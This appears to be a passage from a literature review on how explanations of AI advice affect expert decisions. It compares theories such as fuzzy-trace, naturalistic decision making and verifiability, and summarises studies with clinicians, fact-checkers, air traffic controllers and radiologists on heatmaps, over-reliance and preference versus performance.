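*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) reports a test of the theory on software output, with 205 paid online workers rather than experts. Participants judged whether a web link belonged to a coordinated misinformation campaign, using software that reported how the link had spread on social media. All of them read how the software calculated its figures. A randomly chosen group also read what the figures meant, for example that a high score might indicate a campaign and that most links score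 1 or lower. On a seven-point scale, participants who read only about the calculation rated a clearly coordinated link 1.0 points higher than an uncoordinated one, compared with 2.0 points for those who also read about the meaning. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but the effect on each link taken separately was not. The gain may have come from extra information and not from gist as such, because only the group that read about the meaning was told what counts as evidence of a campaign.

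*The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) also proposed that people encode a system's interpretability and explainability separately. In the same experiment, the online workers' ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.74. That is high for two separate things, although people who like a system may rate it well on everything.

In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) kept the content closer to constant. Their language-model assistant summarised a user's own notes, either as gist or in detail. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants decided more accurately with the summaries than without them. Gist summaries helped them combine the evidence more efficiently, while detailed summaries led them to explore more of it. Exploring more evidence could well be more useful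 than efficiency to a doctor who needs to catch an AI's mistake.

In *Reliance on Gist Is Superior to Verbatim Process in Post-Test Updating*, Lloyd and Reyna (2006) gave 24 resident physicians a graphical display of risk to see whether the equation behind it would hinder them. They found that relying on the gist of the information worked better than processing its exact details when updating estimates after a test. However, the residents could choose whether to open the equation, and those who did may have been the ones already having trouble.

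If experts who saw a system's calculation caught more wrong advice than experts who saw only its meaning, that would count against the theory. This seems likely in the antibiotic example, where the cough was wrongly ticked. Researchers would need to write down the relevant gist before the test, because otherwise a defender of the theory could always reply that the experts had extracted a better gist from the detail.

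### Recognising a familiar pattern

The psychologist Gary Klein and others developed the framework of naturalistic decision making from field studies of people who decide under pressure, such as fire commanders. Its central claim is that experienced people seldom compare options. Recognising a familiar kind of situation brings a workable action to mind, and they imagine how it would turn out before taking it. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

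If experts work this way, an explanation should show them the cues they already use. A radiologist would want to see the blurred edge of a shadow and where the shadow lies in the lung. A student who hasn't learned what a blurred edge suggests would gain much less from seeing it marked.

Broniatowski objects that recognition can't explain which kind of thinking an expert will use. Prompting people to see a problem as medical or statistical can change whether they rely on gist or on detail. People can also recognise both the exact form of something and its gist, and still prefer to decide based on the gist. Broniatowski therefore treats recognition as rote matching and gist as drawing on background knowledge.

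A defender could reply that fire commanders do not match by rote. To recognise a fire as one that started in the basement, a commander needs to know how fires spread and what this one will probably do next. The prompts in the experiments may have changed which cues people looked for. Rote matching is also hard to reconcile with how researchers in the causal-explanation tradition, to which Klein belongs, describe explanation. Broniatowski's own report quotes them calling it "an interaction of statements with knowledge, context, and intention".

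If the reply succeeds, the two theories are closer than Broniatowski suggests and differ mainly over whether to show experts the cues or the conclusion. The naturalistic account would be weakened if radiologists did just as well with marked cues that they don't normally use, or better with a bare conclusion. Rare diseases are also a problem for it, because a doctor can't recognise a pattern she has never seen.

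### Making advice cheaper to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user check the AI's answer. In their clearest example, an AI answers whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze herself to check a "yes". If the AI draws its path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the "yes", but a line that crosses one doesn't prove that there is no other path. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that may take an extremely long time to find but very little time to check.

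A doctor given a heatmap on a lung scan still has to do most of the checking, because the heatmap marks a shadow without identifying it, and identifying it was the original task. The same form of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

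The question also affects how much the user has to check. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI recommends the nearest. Drawing only the path to that exit is of little use, since the user would have to find the other two paths herself. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, although the user would still have to trust that each one was the shortest. Diagnosis is often closer to this second maze, because evidence for pneumonia doesn't show that pneumonia fits better than a partial collapse of the lung.

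On this account, faithfulness matters less than Rudin thinks, at least for a single decision. If the AI answered first and worked out a path to the answer afterwards, the path is an unfaithful explanation, but the user can still check it.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them. In all five, the person with AI outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, a result called synergy. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no synergy, and three showed it with only the AI's answers and confidence scores, without any explanation. Synergy therefore closely matched whether people could verify the answer, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves when the results were already known. Requiring synergy is also stricter than requiring that people do better with an explanation than without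 one.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check from those that make it look more authoritative. In an experiment it reviews, explanations from a language model increased acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers. Over-reliance was lower with source citations and when the wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies.

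Expertise has two opposite effects here. Checking takes knowledge: a marked area on a prostate scan means little to someone who doesn't know where the prostate is or that tumours look dark. But an expert also has less to gain. In an example from Fok and Weld, two people sort images with an accuracy of 80% and 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people see immediately when it is right. They accept those answers and do the rest themselves:

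better sorter: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

weaker sorter: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

The better sorter gains two percentage points and the weaker one gains five. Experts should therefore gain more than novices mainly when novices can't do the check at all. The account would be wrong if experts caught more of an AI's errors with an explanation that made checking no quicker or easier. To test this, researchers would have to measure the effort of checking separately, for instance by timing it.

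Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it judges reliance by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's advice is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would instead judge reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person, given what the person knew.

### The payoff an explanation makes possible

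Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, also judge decisions by their expected payoff. They define a decision by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if she orders it and the patient has the disease, 0 if she orders it and the patient doesn't, and a constant between 0 and 1 if she doesn't order it.

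Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how the available information relates to the disease and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. With information V, and with no information about the individual case, this person's expected payoffs are

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | V) ]

R(∅) = maxₐ E(u(a, s))

The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅). Let X stand for everything known about the case and H for the decisions people make without the explanation. Guo and colleagues define three values:

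- The theoretical value, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain from using the case information well.
- The human-complementary value, R(X) − R(H), is the part of that gain which people's own decisions don't yet capture.
- The behavioural value is the average payoff people actually achieve with the explanation, minus the average they achieve without it.

In an example with invented numbers, 45 of 100 patients have the disease. Fifty patients have a shadow with a blurred edge, and 40 of these have the disease, compared with five of the other 50. The payoff for no biopsy is 0.5, so a biopsy is worthwhile when the disease is more likely than not. A doctor orders a biopsy whenever she notices a blurred edge. She notices 20 of the 50 blurred edges without a heatmap and 40 with one.

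| | Biopsies | Patients with the disease among them | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker, no case information | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctor without the heatmap | 20 | 16 | 0.56 |
| Doctor with the heatmap | 40 | 32 | 0.62 |
| Ideal decision-maker, full case information | 50 | 40 | 0.65 |

The theoretical value is 0.15. The doctor's own decisions already account for 0.06 of it, which leaves a human-complementary value of 0.09. The heatmap's behavioural value is 0.06, two thirds of that 0.09. A specialist who had already noticed all 50 blurred edges would gain nothing from the heatmap and could only lose time or be misled by it.

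Guo and colleagues prove a more general version of this last point. A heatmap is calculated from the scan and the AI's prediction, so an ideal doctor, who had already extracted all the information in both, would learn nothing new from it. The proof assumes that she has all the information the AI used. If the AI also used a blood test that she hasn't opened, an explanation that mentions the test could still help her.

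Some people judge a case less accurately than the data allow, and others have the right beliefs but don't choose the best action. An explanation can help both. It can't help someone who knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the disease, unless it directly states how likely the disease is or how likely the AI is to be right. A heatmap should therefore help most when a doctor knows the signs but misses some, and help little when the reader is a complete novice or a specialist who misses almost none.

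Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Compared with showing only the AI's prediction, also highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. People were poor at this task, so even meaningless highlights may have helped by making them more willing to accept the AI's advice. In a second experiment, in which people judged whether reviews were positive, the explanations added little to the information already reflected in people's own decisions, and accuracy barely changed.

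Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to let people verify the advice. A statement about the AI's overall accuracy contains no information about the patient, but it could lead a doctor to rely more on her own knowledge. Fok and Weld accept something similar when they describe photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there. The two groups disagree partly about whether such knowledge counts as an explanation.

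Most of the decision-theoretic account consists of definitions and proofs, which no experiment could refute, but its estimates can be wrong. If specialists who were estimated to have no room for improvement did better with a heatmap, the researchers must have underestimated the value of the case information or overlooked something the specialists knew. The results also depend on the payoffs. The biopsy example assigns a payoff of 0.5 to every patient without a biopsy, sick or healthy, and few hospitals would accept that for cancer.

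### When help gets in the way

In research on teaching, Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and others found that guidance which helps beginners can stop helping, or even do harm, as learners become more skilled. They call this the expertise reversal effect. Guidance makes up for organised knowledge that beginners lack. More advanced learners already have that knowledge, so reading the guidance and fitting it to what they know uses up some of their limited attention. In studies of electrical apprentices, beginners did better with text built into a circuit diagram, while more experienced apprentices did better with the diagram alone.

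By analogy, a paragraph on what pneumonia looks like could help a medical student but slow down a radiologist. The analogy is limited because classroom guidance is usually correct and concerns the subject, whereas an explanation of AI advice may be wrong and can contain information about the AI that medical training doesn't provide. Even a radiologist who is an expert on pneumonia doesn't know whether the AI based its advice on the patient's shoulder. Expertise reversal is therefore a reason to cut explanations that repeat medical knowledge, but a much weaker reason to cut those that show what the AI used. If specialists gained as much as students from textbook reminders, the effect would not carry over to decision support.

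One recent result resembles expertise reversal, although it comes from neither teaching nor professional work. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a language model had answered competition mathematics problems correctly. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answers and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. Language models that judged the answers without reasoning first were much weaker to begin with, but improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the reasoning. A high starting level doesn't by itself make an explanation useless, because when the same models could reason before judging, they started at 85.0%, about level with the students, and still improved to 90.8%.

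### Where the predictions differ

The table applies each account to a radiologist who receives AI advice on a chest X-ray.

| What the radiologist sees | Fuzzy-trace theory | Naturalistic decision making | Verification account | Decision-theoretic account | Expertise reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the output instead of the calculation | Better decisions | Better only if it shows familiar cues | Worse if the calculation would have exposed a wrong input | Better only if it brings out more information she hadn't used | Better if the calculation repeats what she knows |
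| A heatmap on a cue she had missed | Gain if the cue changes the gist | Gain | Little gain unless the cue settles the diagnosis | Gain if the cue should change her decision | No clear prediction |
| A heatmap on a cue she had already noticed | Little change | Little change, perhaps more speed | Little change | No gain | Possible loss |
| A reason that a novice could check equally well | No clear prediction | She gains more if it uses familiar cues | The novice gains more | Whoever had left more information unused gains more | The novice gains more, and she may lose |

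## What experts say they want from an explanation

Around 1980, most medical advice programs were expert systems, which applied rules that specialists had helped to write. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians about such systems. 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who had not. They rated 15 possible demands from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They gave the highest rating, 1.42, to the demand that a system be able to explain its decisions to physicians. The demand that it never make an incorrect diagnosis got −0.45, the second lowest.

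This ranking makes sense if physicians expected to use the explanations to catch the system's errors. But Teach and Shortliffe concluded that a system should justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", and a persuasive justification is dangerous when the advice is wrong. Nearly half of the physicians also had no experience with computers, so they had to imagine what they were rating.

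In *The Differential Use And Effect Of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) gave a working expert system to 64 partners and managers and 82 junior staff, all insolvency professionals, and looked at which explanations they chose to open. The juniors more often opened definitions and general explanations offered before the recommendation, while the seniors more often opened explanations of procedure and of the recommendation itself. This roughly fits the expertise reversal effect.

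The more the seniors used explanations of the recommendation, the more they followed it. This helps only if the recommendation was sound. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, found that experts were more critical than novices and harder for a knowledge-based system to persuade. The two results are compatible, since a sceptical expert may still accept a recommendation after reading the reasons for it.

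Workers still complain that explanations ignore this difference in experience. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, participants said that detailed explanations annoy experts and that brief ones don't tell trainees enough. One participant sketched a separate design for each group.

### Reasons an expert can weigh

Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, asked six Dutch paediatricians with an average of 18.6 years' experience what information a diagnostic system should give them. The paediatricians read a fictional file on a seven-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and all six diagnosed ADHD. They then imagined a system that gave the same diagnosis, and one that found nothing abnormal. For each, they rated the importance of 20 kinds of information from 1 to 5.

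Everyone gave seven kinds of explanation a 4 or 5 in both situations: the patient information the system used, the evidence for its diagnosis, the evidence against it, other possible diagnoses, how certain the system was, what would make it more certain, and how well it performed on similar cases. Several of these would help a doctor compare diagnoses.

The ratings are less useful for deciding what to leave out. Each of the 20 kinds of information got a 5 from at least one paediatrician, and respondents give nothing up by calling information important on a questionnaire. The paediatricians did expect to need less information once they knew the system. They thought the evidence on both sides and the certainty would stay important, while similar cases and the list of inputs would matter less.

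Schoonderwoerd and colleagues first expressed certainty as the probability that the diagnosis was correct, but found that this could confuse people. If a system gives ADHD 40% and three other diagnoses 20% each, ADHD is the most likely diagnosis, yet a doctor might take "40%" to mean that another diagnosis is more likely. The researchers replaced the number with five levels in ordinary language.

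Professional fact-checkers also have trouble with confidence scores. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents about claims they had recently checked and the tools they used. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a 70% score with no explanation would make him more sceptical. He wanted to know the reason for the doubt, for example that a key report came from a scientist with a history of retracted papers.

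Eight of the ten wanted to see the sources behind an AI verdict so they could check them. They also wanted an explanation of how the tool had worked in terms of their own job. One had found a tool whose makers explained it with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she thought no journalist would understand. She would rather have read that the tool had searched a person's posts from the last 12 months and then filtered them by keyword. Seven wanted to know about a tool's origins and training data to judge when to rely on it. Some had found that tools worked poorly on African accents.

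An explanation in human-style steps may not be faithful to how the tool reached its verdict. The fact-checkers admitted that their own articles make often chaotic research look orderly, and Warren and colleagues point out that language models don't reason the way people do. Even if a tool kept an accurate record of the pages it opened, a neat argument leading from those pages to the verdict might be a justification it wrote afterwards.

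Experts in other fields ask for similar things. In *SpheriCity* (2026), sustainability experts judged a chatbot's credibility by its visible citations and preferred an organised summary of the considerations to one definitive answer. HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient as high risk before deciding whether to act. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 articles and concluded that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results or behaviour. The fact-checkers' interest in training data doesn't fit neatly into either category.

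### Clinicians rate three explanations

The interviews so far concern what experts would like in principle. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, had clinicians rate explanations of actual predictions. Their systems predicted whether a patient with COVID-19 needed to be admitted to hospital or could be treated at home, based on age, symptoms, blood tests, other illnesses and features of the chest X-ray. The clinicians saw three explanations of each case:

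- A Bayesian network, which is a model of how the variables affect one another's probabilities, served as its own explanation.
- SHAP, the feature attribution method that Broniatowski criticised, listed how strongly each input had pushed a second, black-box model towards "hospital" or "home".
- AraucanaXAI explained the same black box by building a small decision tree around the patient, which a reader can follow as if–then rules.

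Five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine took part, all from the hospital in Pavia, Italy, that had treated the patients. After watching a training video, each specialist judged ten cases. They rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how intuitively understandable it was ("understandability") and how much it helped them make a proper decision ("actionability").

SHAP scored highest on both ratings and the Bayesian network lowest. The two ratings generally rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.45. For AraucanaXAI, however, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant among emergency doctors (0.17) and less experienced clinicians (0.27). When asked which explanation suited the case best, infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, while emergency doctors chose SHAP 44% of the time and AraucanaXAI 36%. Two clinicians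 rated each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods.

Two of the ten participants, one from each specialty, thought aloud while they worked. Both averaged 17 seconds on SHAP, between 20 and 30 on the Bayesian network and over 30 on AraucanaXAI. The emergency doctor nevertheless liked AraucanaXAI because it resembled the flowcharts he had in his head, as the theory of naturalistic decision making would predict.

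The clinicians also agreed with 86% of the predictions, even though Bergomi and colleagues had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. In every 100 judgements, they therefore accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions. The two clinicians who had described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed 90% of the time, so their stated attitude did not match their behaviour. The three who said they were familiar with AI agreed less, between 70% and 80% of the time.

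The study can't show which of the three explanations, if any, encouraged clinicians to agree with the predictions, because nobody judged the cases without explanations and the clinicians gave their verdict only after seeing all three. The five correct predictions always came first, which may have built trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the think-aloud sessions suggested that many of the patients with wrong predictions were borderline. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that SHAP's simplicity encourages over-reliance and that the extra effort AraucanaXAI requires might reduce it. To test that, they would need to record decisions before and after each explanation.

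### Controllers watch two agents

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from a project that involves NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. Controllers watched two software agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. The agents issued clearances, which are instructions to change height or heading.

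Procter and colleagues used NIST's distinction between explainability and interpretability, and chose one display for each after talking to air traffic controllers. For explainability, the screen marked the "relevant aircraft", the ones that limit what a selected aircraft can do safely and efficiently. Aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. For interpretability, the screen showed the agent's plans.

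The first agent, Hawk, follows rules. It marks any aircraft that might come too close to the selected one and decides only the next clearance. Because it has no plan beyond that clearance to draw, controllers had to infer its intentions from a scrolling list of past clearances. The second agent, Falcon, is an optimiser. It looks for the most efficient route for an aircraft entering the sector, identifies the aircraft relevant to that route and any others relevant to those, and plans for the whole group together. The screen showed these plans as lines.

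The relevant-aircraft display helped controllers find faults. In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers noticed that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, so the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, and they judged Hawk overcautious. In another case, even with the display, the controllers couldn't work out why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation.

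The experts generally found Hawk, the rule-based agent, easier to interpret than Falcon, the optimiser. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but said there was a lot to take in. This doesn't settle whether rule-based agents are easier to understand than optimisers, because the displays also differed, with Falcon's showing plans for many aircraft and Hawk's showing none.

Understanding an agent's decisions did not make the controllers trust it. They often thought the agents fell short of good controlling, and one described growing steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. According to Procter and colleagues, controllers may distrust an agent that is both transparent and safe if it doesn't work to their standards. An explanation that exposes poor work should lower trust, even though this disappoints designers who hope explanations will win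 users over.

Procter and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part. The controllers only watched, so we can't tell from the sessions whether either display would help them accept good clearances and reject bad ones. Testing that would take a simulator experiment that measures their responses.

### When preference and performance diverge

Experts often rate AI tools more highly when the tools explain more. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers' average trust was 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with little or no explanation. Such ratings don't show that explanations improve experts' work. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of heart specialists and their colleagues, cites research on sepsis treatment as an example of explanations improving clinical performance, but the result it describes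 is that clinicians rated the AI as more useful and felt more confident.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed online participants 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

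In the first experiment, 183 people already knew the fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. Researchers often use this kind of proxy task, a simplified substitute for the real decision, to test whether people understand an AI. Participants did equally well with both explanations (64% correct), and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals.

In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, with or without the AI's help. Among those who saw explanations, the preference reversed, with 63% preferring the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusting it more. However, they caught fewer errors with this explanation.

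| Real decision task | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The difference in the middle row was not statistically significant, but the one in the last row was. Overall accuracy hardly differed, because the AI was right so often. People were still right more often with explanations (74% of the time) than with the AI's advice alone (68%) or with no AI (46%). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

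Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. This is only a possibility, because the group was small and differed from the online participants in other ways. But the same could be true of the controllers and the two clinicians in Pavia, who also thought aloud. A controller who has to comment on every marked aircraft may study the display much more closely than one who is busy directing traffic.

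Later studies have found similar gaps. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people's ratings of explanations correlated only weakly (0.24 at most) with how well they did on the proxy task of predicting the AI's decisions. When only 55% of the explanations were correct, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when all were correct. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations people could act on with empty ones and with none. Actionable explanations significantly improved scores, though not in every comparison with no explanation. The final questionnaire still showed no difference between the groups.

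People sometimes perform better with the explanations they prefer. The 30 participants in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) liked explanations in words best, and they performed better with them than with maps of important features. But those who preferred the maps did not perform best with them, so letting each user choose might not have helped. Participants made fewer mistakes in a row with decision trees, which they liked least, than with either of the other two types.

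Most of these tests did not use experts, who might be better judges of what helps them. But the doctors and medical students in the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues showed the same gap. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians who called explanations helpful became more confident about some of their estimates and less confident about others, while the rest mostly stayed in the middle of the confidence scale. The researchers suggest that the first group used the explanations to judge how confident to be. That would be a benefit if the estimates they felt surer of were also more accurate.

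Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations from a disinformation detector helped lay people identify false information but did not help journalists. The fact-checkers had asked for sources and search steps that they could check, which a written explanation doesn't necessarily include, so the experiment doesn't show that they were wrong to ask for explanations.

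## Experiments with clinicians on heatmaps, examples and risk factors

Researchers can test whether a badly placed heatmap makes clinicians doubt a diagnosis by building an AI with a known fault, showing clinicians its heatmaps, and measuring how often they still accept its diagnoses.

### A model built to be wrong

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this kind, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was a cause. They assessed two cases without AI, then six in which they also saw an AI's rating of each possible cause. The ratings came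 from a reasonably accurate model in three of those six cases and from a deliberately biased model in the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

Working alone, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between those two drops could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may have reduced the biased model's harm somewhat, but they clearly didn't undo it.

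Low bone density is a sign of age, so the heatmaps for the age-based model highlighted bones outside the lungs. This was a clear clue that the model was relying on age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To use the clue, a clinician has to know that highlighted areas influenced the output, that bones are no evidence of pneumonia, and that a model can make the same mistake for a whole group of patients. Nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. The researchers suggested that more training, or explanations in words, might work better.

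In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation with 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians, most of whom were still in training. Each physician opened eight chest X-rays and then saw simulated AI advice, which was correct for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes drawn around the important regions, a local explanation. The other saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the X-ray. The researchers treated this as a global explanation.

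When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical images. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. At the experiment's reliability of 75%, this works out as

boxes: 0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6 = 75.5%

typical images: 0.75 × 85.3 + 0.25 × 26.1 = 70.5%

Physicians were therefore more accurate with boxes, but with either explanation they made a wrong diagnosis about three in four times when the advice was wrong. They also spent about four seconds less on the advice when it came with boxes, and agreed with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. Physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ significantly between the groups.

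Expertise unexpectedly affected when the boxes helped. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes only if the AI's stated confidence was low, while the other physicians did better with them only if it was high. Three experienced radiologists had drawn the boxes, so the experiment tested well-placed marks and provides little evidence about the blurrier maps that software produces. It also had no group that received the advice without an explanation.

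### Radiologists and factory workers

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, made that comparison using a working AI and its own heatmaps. They asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, and randomly assigned them to see either an AI score alone or the score with a heatmap. In a parallel experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. They mainly measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty cases and the share of normal cases that people judge correctly.

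| | Workers, score alone | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score alone | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Senoner and colleagues conclude that experts with heatmaps were more likely to follow correct advice and to overrule wrong advice, but only the factory workers overruled wrong advice more often. Radiologists did so less often with heatmaps, though this may well be chance. The AI was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays, so the drop amounts to about a third of an image per radiologist.

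Radiologists with and without heatmaps found the same share of lesions, 90.4%, compared with 71.4% for the AI. The improvement in balanced accuracy with heatmaps must therefore have come entirely from the 43 X-rays without a lesion, where radiologists averaged about ten false alarms with heatmaps and about 14 without. Neither radiologists nor workers took longer with heatmaps.

Fok and Weld's verification account may explain why only the workers got better at catching errors. The factory heatmaps highlighted deviations from a faultless board. A worker who sees an empty socket at the bright spot has confirmed the defect, and one who sees nothing wrong there can dismiss the warning. A bright spot on a lung is much less conclusive. The factory AI was also much more accurate, so the task was not the only difference between the two experiments.

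Heatmaps added less in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, even though the heatmaps always came last, when the surgeons had had the most practice.

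### Where the model looked

A common way of producing heatmaps, Grad-CAM, shows why they leave so much of the work to the clinician. An image network first turns an X-ray into many small grids. Each grid has high values wherever one learned pattern appears, such as an edge or a texture. The later parts of the network use these grids to calculate a score for pneumonia. Grad-CAM then works backwards:

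1. It calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly. The average over the whole grid is that pattern's weight, w.
2. At each location it multiplies the value a in every grid by the grid's weight and adds up the results. It sets negative totals to zero, so brightness = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …).
3. It enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it in.

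Suppose one grid responds to blurred shadows and another to a grainy texture that comes from a particular hospital's X-ray machine, and both have a weight of 0.5. At one spot in the lower right lung, the first patient has a value of 0.8 for the shadow and 0 for the texture, and the second patient has the reverse. The brightness is 0.4 in both cases, so the two heatmaps look the same there. But only the shadow is a good reason for the AI to suspect pneumonia. Because step 2 adds the grids together, the heatmap shows where the AI detected a pattern but not which pattern it detected.

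This makes a heatmap better at exposing some faults than others. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* cites work on models for detecting COVID-19 that relied on side markers, annotations and the borders of X-rays. A heatmap can reveal that a model relies on a side marker, because the marker is far from the lungs, but not that it relies on the wrong feature inside the lungs.

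A heatmap in the expected place is weak evidence of sound reasoning. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for a chest X-ray model. They judged that 95% matched the expected area of disease completely or partly, but in 9% they saw signs that the model was responding to artefacts. The AI's diagnosis was correct in all 100 cases, so the review doesn't show how the maps look when the AI is wrong. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to determine how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation similarly let them check individual lesions but not how the system had got from the lesions to a stage.

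### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that explains its diagnosis by outlining an area of a skin lesion and naming the established sign of melanoma, or of a harmless mole, that it found there. Dermatologists already look for these signs, so this kind of explanation is close to what naturalistic decision making recommends.

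Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images, half of them melanomas, after seeing the AI's diagnosis but no explanation. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images again with the explanations added. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant but small gain. With 16 images, one more correct answer is worth 6.25 percentage points, so the gain comes to one extra correct diagnosis for roughly every two dermatologists. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 didn't change.

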